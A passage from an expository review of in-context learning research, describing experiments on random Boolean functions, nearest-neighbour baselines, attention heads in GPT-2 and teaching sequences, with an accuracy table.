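Measuring attention inside the model helps somewhat. Gao and Gao's reader heads divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among matching labels, as a normalised vote would, provided all the labels lose attention in proportion. But in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, an example's share of attention depended on what the other examples contained, which could not happen in a vote with fixed similarities. Attention weights are not the same as influence on the answer, so an experiment on the ratio would have to measure the answer.

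### Functions that were not in the training data

All these tests are harder to interpret on familiar tasks, because the model may have learned the answer in training. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using random Boolean functions, which turn a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. One example is the conjunction "the first and third bits are both 1".

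Researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B labelled bit strings and asked them to label another. With strings of up to seven bits, all three models did at least as well as a nearest-neighbour rule. With 15 bits, GPT-4 still did slightly better than that rule. The models must have been using the examples, since they couldn't have learned in training which function the researchers had picked to label the strings.

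However, matching a nearest-neighbour rule is a modest achievement, and we would expect it of a sharp vote. Seven bits also allow only 2,187 conjunctions, out of $2^{128}$ Boolean functions. There are only 128 different inputs, so a long prompt may contain the query itself.

In a second experiment, researchers looked for the vote inside GPT-2. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only new input and output layers around it. When nearest-neighbour prediction generated the labels, this hybrid was almost always right. Some of its attention heads attended to the label of the nearest earlier input. These heads resemble the induction heads that match on similarity. A model of the same size with random fixed weights did little better than chance, so the ability must have come from training on text.

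Small transformers trained on the Boolean tasks did much better than nearest neighbours. The table gives their accuracy on the last input of each prompt, after 69 to 139 labelled examples, alongside that of a feedforward network trained by gradient descent on the same examples.

| Task | Constant answer | Nearest neighbour | Network trained by gradient descent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
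| Conjunction of some of 28 bits | 69.9% | 81.3% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Majority over some of 28 bits | 55.5% | 67.8% | 84.0% | 91.5% |
| Labels set by the nearest neighbour | 49.6% | 100.0% | not tested | 100.0% |
| Whether two hidden bits out of ten differ | 50.6% | 81.7% | 100.0% | 53.7% |

On the task in the last row, the transformer did hardly better than guessing, although both nearest-neighbour prediction and a network trained by gradient descent can learn the task from the examples. The transformer was evidently using neither method there. An account of in-context learning should predict a model's failures as well as its successes, and few of the experiments on language models test for this.

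The same transformer can also use different methods on different prompts. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested this with teaching sequences, which are the shortest lists of examples that identify a function. For the conjunction "the first and third bits are both 1", one such sequence is:

```
1010 -> 1
1111 -> 1
0111 -> 0
1101 -> 0
```

The first two strings agree only on the first and third bits, so no other bit can be required. The last two show that each of these bits is necessary. A learner restricted to conjunctions can therefore label every string correctly. A plain vote ties two to two, and a nearest-neighbour rule gets 0010 wrong because the closest example is 1010.

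Transformers trained on prompts that began with a teaching sequence were right on every input that followed it. Those trained on ordinary random examples could not use teaching sequences and needed more examples. Transformers trained only on teaching sequences did badly without them. But a transformer trained on a mixture did nearly as well as possible on both kinds of prompt. It used the quick method when the prompt had a teaching sequence and the slower one otherwise.

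If language models can switch in the same way, any result above may hold only for the kind of prompt tested. To separate the three explanations, a study would have to make all five changes to the same prompts, in the same model, and record individual answers each time. The studies here each make one or two of the changes, mostly in different models and on different tasks.
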